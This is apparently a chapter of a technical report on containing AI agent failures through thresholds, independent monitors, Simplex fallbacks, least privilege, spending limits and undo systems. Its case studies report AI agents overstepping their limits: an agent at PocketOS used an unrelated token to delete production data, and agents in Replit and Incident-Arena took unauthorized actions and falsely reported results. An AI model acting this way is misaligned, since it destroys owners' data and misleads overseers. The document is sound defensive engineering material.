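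The best threshold also depends on the stakes. If the clerk's review costs $5 and a wrong refund costs $100, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. For a $100,000 payment, a review is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 0.005%. An owner has no practical way to verify that the chance of a mistake is that low, so payments of that size should always go to a person.

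### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

A threshold may have worked well on past claims partly by luck. *Conformal risk control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this. Recent work such as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the method to language models.

The owner first chooses a limit, α, on the share of claims that the agent may get wrong. The owner then collects n past claims that played no part in building the agent, and counts how many wrong decisions it would have acted on at each threshold. The method selects the lowest threshold that satisfies:

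(wrong decisions acted on + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next claim also being a mistake. With 1,000 past claims and a limit of 2%, a threshold qualifies if it lets the agent act on at most 19 wrong decisions, since 20 / 1,001 is just under 2%. The lowest qualifying threshold in the table is 90%.

The guarantee is that, on average, the agent will act wrongly on no more than 2% of all claims, counting those it refers in the total. The table shows an error rate of 2.5% among the claims it handles, which an owner could easily mistake for a breach of the guarantee. Limiting that rate directly is harder, because raising the threshold can increase it if the decisions excluded are mostly correct. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) attempts to solve this problem.

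The guarantee also requires past and future claims to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. In practice, the new claims must come from the same mix as the old ones, and the agent must not have changed. A new model version breaks this assumption, and so does a wave of fraud by people who have learned which claims the agent approves. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its thresholds on held-out data, but it claims no conformal guarantee because this assumption can fail.

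*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) shows how a fixed threshold can fail on a live stream of questions. With a fixed threshold, the model acted on 82.3% of questions and was wrong on 24% of those, which exceeds a 20% limit. The 24% figure is within a 25% limit, but the running error rate rose above 25% at some point in 15 of 20 runs. The paper's method stayed within every limit throughout and acted more than twice as often as several other risk-control methods.

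The owner of the refund agent should therefore recalibrate the threshold after any change to the agent, and whenever a drift alarm suggests that the claims have changed. Even then, this version of the method limits only the number of mistakes, so it would treat a wrong payment of $100,000 the same as one of $5.

### A checkpoint the agent cannot change

Abstention does not prevent mistakes that the agent makes with high confidence. An independent monitor can catch some of them because it does not rely on the agent's confidence in its own work.

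Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. They want permissions and independent policy gates to enforce the agent's instructions so that it cannot waive them. In the refund system, a checkpoint, not the agent, would hold the password for the payment software. The agent would send each proposed payment to the checkpoint, which would release the money only if the payment passed every check. The agent would have no access to the checkpoint's rules or records.

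Ancel (2022), writing about drones, says that a monitor should be simpler and less likely to fail than the system it watches. A checkpoint that runs on a page of ordinary code can meet this standard, but one that runs on another large language model may not.

Fixed rules work well for blocking actions that are always wrong, such as refunding more than the customer paid or deleting the payment log. They are fast, and an auditor can read them. But they cover only what somebody thought of in advance, and a series of permitted actions can still do harm. For example, an agent can get around a limit on single payments by splitting a claim into several smaller ones. A limit on the customer's daily total would stop this, but nobody can write a rule for every harmful sequence.

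A learned monitor can look for less predictable patterns. *Sentry* (2026) checks each action along with the agent's five most recent cycles of reasoning, action and result. If the action is invalid, Sentry prompts the agent for a corrected one. If the action is valid but the agent is repeating itself or making claims that its evidence doesn't support, Sentry diagnoses the problem and gives the agent guidance drawn from earlier recoveries. It saves new guidance only after confirming that the agent recovered.

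Monitors that check actions are also growing more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### How many failures monitors catch

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) compared several kinds of monitor on 2,823 agent runs. One of them, a learned monitor, trains only on successful runs. It predicts the next step using measurements such as the wording of the output and the tools the agent calls, then applies the CUSUM method described earlier to the differences between the predicted and actual steps. This takes less than a millisecond per step.

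Dubey also wrote fixed checks. One recalculates the agent's stated total from the data its tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. A third approach used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on a separate set of examples.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor | 54% | 17% |
| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
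| Recalculated totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| AI judge (separate examples) | 55% | 5% |

Dubey had designed the fixed checks after looking at failures in the same set of runs, which could have inflated their results. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the two together caught 93% of failures and again gave no false alarms. But the tasks suited this approach because their answers were totals that software could recalculate, whereas it has no such way to check whether a customer is telling the truth about a damaged jacket.

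The learned monitor and the AI judge had different weaknesses. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which it received corrupted data. On the same runs, the learned monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases. On other collections of runs, it usually caught agents stuck in a loop but missed most cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. None of the learned monitors could detect a number that was wrong but plausible, because that requires comparing the number with an outside source.

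A monitor's accuracy can also drop sharply when the agent changes. When Dubey trained the learned monitor on one company's model and used it on another's, it performed no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of successful runs. Retraining on the new model restored its accuracy. On a public collection of runs that another team had recorded, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures at a setting meant to allow 5% false alarms. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the first error, so the monitor had little time to accumulate evidence.

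Assumptions about a monitor's accuracy can also be badly wrong. Dubey originally assumed a judge would catch 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. In a simulation using those figures, calling the judge only when the lightweight monitor flagged a step kept 82% of the detections the judge would have made by checking every step. When the simulation used the judge's measured accuracy, that share fell to 43%.

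Detection is most useful when the agent can still correct its work. When the fixed checks flagged a run, Dubey returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue from there. Retrying without a hint repaired 16% of the failures, and telling the agent which check had failed repaired 45%. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%. Supplying the calculated figures gave no further improvement. These tests used small open models, one older commercial model and mostly simple tasks, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

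### Why most alarms can be false

Nearly half of the runs behind the table failed, so about three in four of the learned monitor's alarms were real. If only one run in 1,000 had failed, the same monitor would have produced about 300 false alarms for every real one. The share of alarms that are real depends on the *base rate*, which is how common dangerous actions are in the first place:

share of alarms that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

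Here d is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor catches, b is the base rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor that detects 95% of dangerous actions catches 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, it produces 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, fewer than one in a hundred, are real.

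| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Detecting more of the dangerous actions would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. Even if a monitor caught all 100 dangerous actions, about 99% of its alarms would still be false if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%. The fixed checks gave no false alarms in 127 successful runs, but this is not enough to show that they are accurate enough, because checks with a true false-alarm rate of about 2% could produce the same result by luck. Another of Dubey's checks, which tests whether a tool's response has a valid form, gave no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. That is much stronger evidence, but the true rate could still be about 0.16%.

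The burden of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If the software only prompts the agent to check its work, 10,000 false alarms may cause little disruption. If a clerk spends five minutes on each, the work takes about 830 hours.

An owner can raise the share of alarms that are real by monitoring only the actions that could do serious harm. If all 100 dangerous actions are among 20,000 payments, a monitor that checks only payments produces 199 false alarms, and about a third of its alarms are real.

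A second monitor could review the alarms from the first. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, about 47% of the remaining alarms would be real, and the pair would still catch 90 of the 100 dangerous actions. But the two monitors may make the same errors, as the voters in the previous section did. They may also be good at detecting different things, like Dubey's judge and learned monitor. In that case, requiring both to agree would discard many real alarms.

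### The Simplex architecture

Some systems, such as one flying an aircraft, must keep working even after an action is blocked. The *Simplex architecture* does this by handing control to a simpler controller. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) sets out the reasoning. According to Crenshaw (2008), the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the capable one.

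Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. Engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works, but they cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, while protective software prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any. A single pass through the list then checks that the items are in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

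Checking a command to a physical system is harder, because software often cannot tell whether the command is the right one. In Sha's solution, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still recover if the capable controller's command went ahead. If not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows it. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose main flight software is sophisticated and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses well-understood control laws from the Boeing 747. The main software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

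This approach differs from the voting systems in the previous section, which depend on several components making different mistakes. According to Foo's lecture *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha argued that a simple, reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity. The core must still be separate, because it offers no protection if the capable controller can corrupt it or use up the computing time it needs.

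### Switching while recovery is still possible

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The run-time monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the *recoverable region*, the set of conditions from which the simple fallback controller can still keep the system safe.

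For a car that brakes in a straight line, the distance needed to stop is:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration from braking. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 39 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second it needs about 79. A monitor that always braked 50 metres from the wall would brake earlier than necessary at the lower speed and too late at the higher one.

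Real systems have many more variables, so engineers often cannot write the region as a formula. Yang, Islam and colleagues use a mathematical proof called a barrier certificate to identify a region from which the simple controller is guaranteed to recover. Another method repeatedly simulates the recovery while the system runs, and switches to the simple controller when the simulated path comes too close to danger. Both methods depend on an accurate model of the system, so a car that brakes less well on ice than the model predicts will switch too late.

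The designer also has to decide when the capable controller gets control back. If it returns as soon as the danger has passed, it may cause the same danger again, and control can switch back and forth between the two. Many designs therefore keep the simple controller in charge until the system meets a separate condition, such as passing a human inspection.

For the refund agent, the recoverable region might be the period when the bank can still cancel a payment. If the bank allows 30 minutes, a monitor that reviews payments every hour will miss the deadline for many of them.

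The monitor and the simple controller make no assumptions about how the capable controller works, so an owner who replaces the AI model does not have to verify them again. This helps considerably when providers change their models often. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the architecture should add to confidence in the capable controller, not substitute for it.

Software can guarantee only what engineers can define precisely. It can ensure that no refund exceeds the purchase price, but not that each customer deserved one. *GURU* (2026), a system of AI agents for engineering and operations, deals with this by giving the agents tasks for which a verified alternative exists, such as a conventional solver. A rules engine decides between the agent and the alternative. Much of the work that companies want from AI agents has no verified alternative, which is often why they want an agent.

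### From fighter jets to drones

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues report that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot corresponds to the capable but unverifiable controller in a Simplex architecture.

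Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre, and takes over when that path would come too close to the terrain. In 1995, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, to find out how long the system should wait before taking over. They concluded that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground.

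The designers of the aircraft's collision-avoidance system ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, and pilots can turn it off. This order makes sense because the system protects nobody if pilots disable it, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. In lifts, preventing a door from closing on a person matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a needless reopening is only a small annoyance.

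An abrupt switch to a fallback can also disrupt a safe manoeuvre. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests, on a modified F-16, of a system that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. Far from any limit, the pilot has full control. As the aircraft approaches a limit on altitude, position or acceleration, the backup's share grows, up to 100% if necessary. The aircraft stayed within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed them. A human flew the aircraft, so the flights did not test the system with an AI at the controls.

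The same approach has become a standard for drones. NASA says its experiments with drones that had several monitors led the standards body ASTM to publish the first version in 2017. Under the 2021 version, *F3269-21*, a safety monitor disengages a complex function and starts a recovery function if the complex one is working incorrectly or putting the aircraft in danger. One of the standard's worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot (ASTM, 2021).

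Testing cannot cover every situation an AI-controlled machine will encounter, and full verification is often infeasible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends an architecture in which the AI keeps control only while the conditions that make its behaviour safe hold.

### AI in industrial control systems

Power stations, water works and factories already have simple automatic controllers, which can serve as a fallback for AI. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cyber-security agency CISA and partners from seven countries including the United States, explains how operators should use these controllers.

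The agencies say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They observe that operators typically use smaller predictive models near the equipment and language models in business systems, possibly with data exported from the plant. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data to the AI but the AI has no standing connection to the plant.

Where AI influences a physical process, the agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to limit the AI's active control when no person is involved. They also want operators to know how a monitor's false alarms compare with the base rate of real problems.

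Suppose an AI model sets the pump speed at a water works. An older controller could hold the pumps at a fixed speed whenever the model's output arrives late, falls outside a safe range or conflicts with a separate pressure sensor. The guidance leaves the thresholds to each operator, which is reasonable because plants differ, but an operator could follow it and still choose poor thresholds. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand, which would make manual control an unreliable fallback.

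GURU reports that the US regulator expects nuclear plants to use physics-based models in safety-significant roles. It also notes that identical copies of digital control software can all fail from the same fault. A fallback should therefore not use the same software, sensors or cloud provider as the system it replaces.

### Choosing a safe state

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. Many fallbacks simply halt the system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists halting among the usual jobs of a safe controller. But stopping is an action with its own consequences:

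| System | If it simply stops | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a fast road | The car behind may hit it | Slow down and stop off the road |
| Aeroplane in flight | It cannot stop in the air | Circle at a safe height |
| Hospital ventilator | The patient may be unable to breathe | Deliver steady breaths at settings a clinician has chosen, and sound an alarm |
| Pain-relief pump | The patient may be in pain, but an overdose is less likely | Give no further doses until a nurse has checked |
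| Refund agent | A payment may go out without a record of it | Finish recording the current payment and hold new ones |

When choosing a fallback, a designer should compare the harm from stopping with the harm from continuing in a simpler way. A patient who depends on a ventilator can survive only minutes without it, so an AI that adjusts the ventilator needs a fallback that keeps delivering air. A morphine pump should stop instead, because it can do the most harm by continuing. Sha uses such a pump as an example of a device that has to stay safe whatever its user does.

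The system must also be able to reach the safe state from wherever it is when the main controller fails. A car in the middle lane of a motorway needs enough working sensors, steering and power to cross to the hard shoulder. If it has lost its cameras, braking gently in its lane may be the best option left. Designers therefore often need a series of safe states, each requiring less working equipment than the one before.

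How long the system can stay in fallback mode also matters. A parked car can wait for hours, but a circling aeroplane has to land before its fuel runs out. The refund agent can hold payments until customers begin to miss the money they are owed. Within that time, somebody has to repair the main system or take over its work.

A state that is safe for one machine may be unsafe when many enter it together, as happened when Waymo's cars stalled during the San Francisco power cut. Fleet designers have to consider how many cars the staff can help at once and where the others will wait.

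False alarms do more harm when the fallback is risky. Suppose a monitor wrongly triggers an emergency stop once every 10,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these stops causes a collision. The monitor then causes one collision every 10 million miles, and it improves safety only if it prevents more harm than these collisions cause. If the car could pull over instead, at a tenth of the risk, the same monitor would cause one collision every 100 million miles.

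The designer also has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. A refund checkpoint should block payments if it stops working, because a delayed refund does little harm. Auto GCAS instead leaves the pilot in control if one of its supporting systems fails, because a recovery based on faulty navigation data could steer the aircraft into the ground. In both cases, people need to know that the protection is gone. Hobbs and colleagues recommend regular "heartbeat" signals, whose absence shows that a component has stopped, and checks that incoming data are within a reasonable range.

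## Limiting and undoing damage

Monitors and fallback modes miss some failures, so a system's owner also has to limit the damage one wrong action can do and prepare to repair it. A database deletion in April 2026 is a useful example because both the company that lost the data and the company that stored it published accounts of what happened.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April. The company was using the coding tool Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a test copy of the system. When the agent ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk at the cloud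 company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do this, the agent needed a *token*, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete live data. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway commands. Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

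The backups also seemed to be gone, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

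Crane announced on 27 April that the data had been recovered, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had apparently restored everything. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps off-site disaster backups even for customers who have not set up their own, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

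### The agent's error and the missing barriers

The agent used a token meant for something else, took a destructive step nobody had requested, and did not check what the step would affect. When Crane asked why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of its reasoning at the time, since a model can write a plausible explanation for almost anything afterwards. Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation of the cybersecurity-test incidents for a similar reason.

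The agent's instructions told it never to run destructive or irreversible commands on the company's code unless the user asked. Such an instruction may influence what an agent chooses to do, but it has no effect on what Railway's servers accept. Several barriers that could have stopped the request, or made it harmless, were missing:

| Barrier | What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
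| Narrow permissions | A token created for web domains could delete volumes | A token that works only for domains |
| Protected credentials | The agent found the token in an unrelated file | A token that expires quickly, stored where the agent cannot read it |
| Separate test and live systems | A task in the test system reached live data | Test credentials that the live system rejects |
| Confirmation | Railway acted on the first request | Approval from a person through a separate channel |
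| Delayed deletion | The API deleted at once, although Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours | The same delay for every route |
| Independent backups | The backups disappeared from view with the volume | Copies in a different account |

Confirmation has to come from outside the agent. If Railway had required only that the user type "DELETE", the agent could have typed it. Crane therefore wants vendors to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner.

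Crane wrote that every Railway token gives unrestricted access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, and apart from a login system for third-party apps, Abdelwahab mentioned no way to limit a token to one type of operation.

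### What Railway changed

Railway now delays every deletion made through its API by 48 hours, and the customer can undo it during that time. It also delays deleting the backups, and it plans to make clear how much access each token gives.

The 48-hour delay only helps customers who notice the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on Friday and the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours have passed and the delay has expired. In the Railway forum thread *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a customer asked in May 2026 to have a deleted project restored, and a Railway employee replied that it could no longer be recovered. The delay should be longer than the longest time a deletion might go unnoticed, such as a holiday weekend.

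An agent with permission to edit a database can also empty it without triggering the delay, because the volume itself stays in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had erased data with a command inside the database. A reply in the thread called this a very different scenario from the PocketOS case, where the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's own API.

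### Keeping an agent's reach small

*Least privilege* means giving a system only the permissions it needs for its current job. Pan and colleagues include it among their controls on agents' conduct. The refund agent, for example, might receive a token that can issue refunds of up to $500 on existing orders and do nothing else. If the token expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file a month later cannot use it.

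Keeping test and live systems separate protects against an agent that confuses the two. The Replit deletion mentioned earlier happened in July 2025, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases, and it now says its agent cannot modify a production database.

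An *isolated environment*, or sandbox, restricts which files and other computers an agent can reach. The safest default is to deny all network access and allow only the addresses that the task requires. This would have blocked the PocketOS request unless the task required Railway's API, in which case the token's permissions would have had to stop the deletion.

*Staged changes* let an agent prepare a change without putting it into effect. Railway's dashboard can collect several changes and show the customer what will differ first. A developer who saw "delete production volume" in a list of fixes to a test system would probably have rejected it. Railway also recommends that agents use its purpose-built connection, which offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse those tools, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he claims that the connection makes it impossible for an agent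 to "go rogue".

Backups also need protection from the agent, so they should be in a separate account that blocks deletion of recent copies, under credentials the agent never sees. Staff also have to practise restoring them. In both the Replit and PocketOS cases, the owner learned what was recoverable only after the data had gone. Replit's agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. At PocketOS, Railway's own screen was misleading about what could be recovered.

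A backup can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of the finished episodes of *The Challenge Sverige* and found human error and no AI involvement. In October 2026, Landymore, in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, had relayed a Swedish newspaper's report that an AI agent erased them. A working backup would have saved the episodes in either case, but the backup had failed, so the producers had to edit the series again from the raw footage, which pushed its launch into 2027.

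### Circuit breakers and spending limits

Some failures do their damage through many small actions. A *circuit breaker* is software that cuts off a component when too many of its actions fail, much as an electrical breaker cuts the current. It has three states:

- *Closed*: actions go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- *Open*: the breaker blocks every action for a set time.
- *Half-open*: when that time is up, the breaker allows a few trial actions. If they succeed, it closes. If any fails, it opens again.

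Suppose the refund agent's breaker opens when five of the last 20 payments have failed. If the agent starts to fail half the time, the breaker opens after about ten payments. False alarms are rare because, at the agent's normal failure rate of 1%, the chance of five failures in any given 20 payments is less than two in a million.

A trial with more actions is more likely to expose an agent that still fails. An agent that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three payments right in a three-payment trial, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all ten right in a ten-payment trial. The longer trial may result in several more wrong payments, but the owner can reduce the harm by choosing small ones.

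A circuit breaker needs some sign that an action has failed. If the agent misplaces a decimal point, the payment software may still report that the payment succeeded, and the breaker will not trip. A spending limit works without any judgement about whether a payment is right. The earlier limit of $500 on each payment would still allow 1,000 wrong payments in a day, which would cost $500,000. Adding a total limit of $5,000 an hour would reduce the loss to at most $15,000 if staff take three hours to notice a problem. If reaching the hourly limit also stops the agent until someone investigates, it can lose at most $5,000.

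### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The 2012 failure at the American stockbroker Knight Capital showed how much damage fast software can do without such limits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. Before a new trading programme began on 1 August, Knight installed new software on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so orders for the new programme activated it again. In 2005, Knight had also moved the function that signalled to this code when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the code afterwards. It therefore kept sending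 orders that Knight had already filled.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, leaving Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Knight ultimately lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have triggered within about a second. At the same rate of loss, stopping there would have cost roughly $140,000.

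The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that entered the router with those that left it. This check could have revealed the problem without identifying the old code, because the router was sending out millions of orders after receiving only 212.

Knight's staff made things worse when they tried to undo the update. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old code then started to run on those servers as well. Rollback is safe only if the earlier version still works with everything around it, including settings that have changed since.

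Knight stayed connected to the market while its staff looked for the cause. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A *shutdown switch* makes disconnecting quick, but the company also has to decide in advance who may use it and under what conditions, so that staff don't lose time asking permission. The switch should work outside the agent, for example by cancelling its access tokens and blocking its network access, because an agent that has made a mistake may not obey a request to stop. People can use a switch to stop a failure that lasts for minutes, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to stop it. Failures that fast need automatic limits.

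### Undo in STRATUS

Databases use *transactions* to prevent half-finished work. A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, applies this idea to AI agents that repair faulty cloud systems. One agent detects a problem, a second diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails.

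STRATUS follows a rule called *transactional no-regression*: after each attempted repair, the system must be no worse than before. It measures how bad things are with a score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights, w₁ to w₃, reflect how much each kind of problem matters. A complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair then goes through these steps:

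1. Lock the system so that no other agent can change it.
2. Record the current state and its severity.
3. Run a repair plan of at most 20 commands.
4. Measure the severity again.
5. Keep the changes if the system has not crashed and the severity is no higher than at the start. Otherwise, undo them in reverse order.

Severity can rise during a repair. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the result. In another, a bad software image raises it from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the original state. If undo always works and only one agent makes changes at a time, the severity after any number of attempts can never exceed the severity at the start. Customers can still suffer during an attempt, because the guarantee covers only the severity once the attempt has ended.

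STRATUS rejects commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They also tried versions without undo:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
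|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent could start again from a clean state, probably because each failed repair left new problems for the next attempt. The best competing system solved six problems, in about a quarter of the time and at about a quarter of the cost.

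The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 13 problems. On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, but in eight cases it relied on the artificial faults disappearing when it restarted the affected component. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this might not work on real faults, such as a wrong setting that survives a restart.

The rule also depends on what the severity score measures. Deleting the backups might not set off an alert and would not make any machine unhealthy, so the score alone would not prevent it. STRATUS relies on its separate ban on irreversible commands to catch such actions, and Chen and colleagues accept that the ban may miss some. A repair can also pass the check and fail an hour later. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a newer benchmark of 20 repair tasks, found that current agents still make repairs that do not last, declare success too early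 and take unauthorized actions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%.

### When the effects are spread across several systems

STRATUS works mainly within one cloud platform, where the software can record each change. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that an ordinary agent may edit files, update a database and call an outside web service in the same task, and that each of these systems keeps its own history or none. It proposes giving each task an identifier that every system records with the changes made for that task. To cancel the task, software would restore an earlier version where one exists and otherwise take a corrective action.

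The identifier also helps when several agents work at once. Suppose the refund agent corrupts a customer's record at 10:05, and another agent corrects that customer's address at 10:10. Restoring the whole database to 10:00 would erase both changes. With identifiers, the owner can reverse the first change and keep the second. STRATUS avoids this problem by letting only one agent make changes at a time, which is safer but slower.

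Restoring one system can also leave its records inconsistent with another's. When PocketOS first restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected reconciling the records to take weeks.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Some effects leave the owner's systems altogether. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) cites a theory that sorts agents' actions into four grades. Applied to the refund agent, they might look like this:

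| Grade | Example | What to do after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (repeating it changes nothing further) | Mark a claim as approved | Repeat it safely |
| Reversible | Change an address while keeping the old one on file | Restore the old address |
| Compensable | Pay a refund to the wrong customer | Ask for the money back and pay the right customer |
| Irreversible | Email one customer's bank details to another | Warn the affected customer and replace the account number |

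A *compensating action* offsets an earlier action without erasing it, and it may fail. For example, a customer who is asked to return $400 received by mistake may already have spent it. Cancelling a payment is much easier than recovering one, so the owner should hold payments for as long as customers can tolerate. Messages should also be held, because nothing can reverse a stranger having read one. If software waits ten minutes before sending an agent's emails, a wrong address can be caught in time.

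If the connection drops just after the agent sends a refund, the agent cannot tell whether it went through. The owner can give each refund a unique reference number and have the payment software ignore a second request with the same number. This makes the refund idempotent, so the agent can retry without sending the money twice.

Physical acts often have no compensating action. A robot cannot restore a glass vial it has broken, and a pump cannot remove a dose of morphine it has delivered. For such acts, the owner has to rely on checks beforehand, such as the checkpoint in the previous section, and on small steps that leave time to stop. The pump, for example, can give a small dose and wait for its effect before giving more. Spare parts, an antidote or a trained emergency crew can shorten the harm from an act that cannot be undone.

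### Why fast repair matters

*Availability* is the share of time that a system is working. It depends on how long the system runs before it fails and how long it takes to repair:

availability = time to failure / (time to failure + time to repair)

A system that fails once every 100 hours of operation is available 77% of the time (100 / 130) if each repair takes 30 hours, and 99.9% of the time (100 / 100.1) if each repair takes six minutes. To reach 99.9% with 30-hour repairs, the system would have to run for about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, between failures. Keeping a tested backup is often easier than making an agent 300 times as reliable.

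Repair time has to include the time it takes to notice the failure. If the repair takes six minutes but nobody notices for five hours, availability falls to about 95%.

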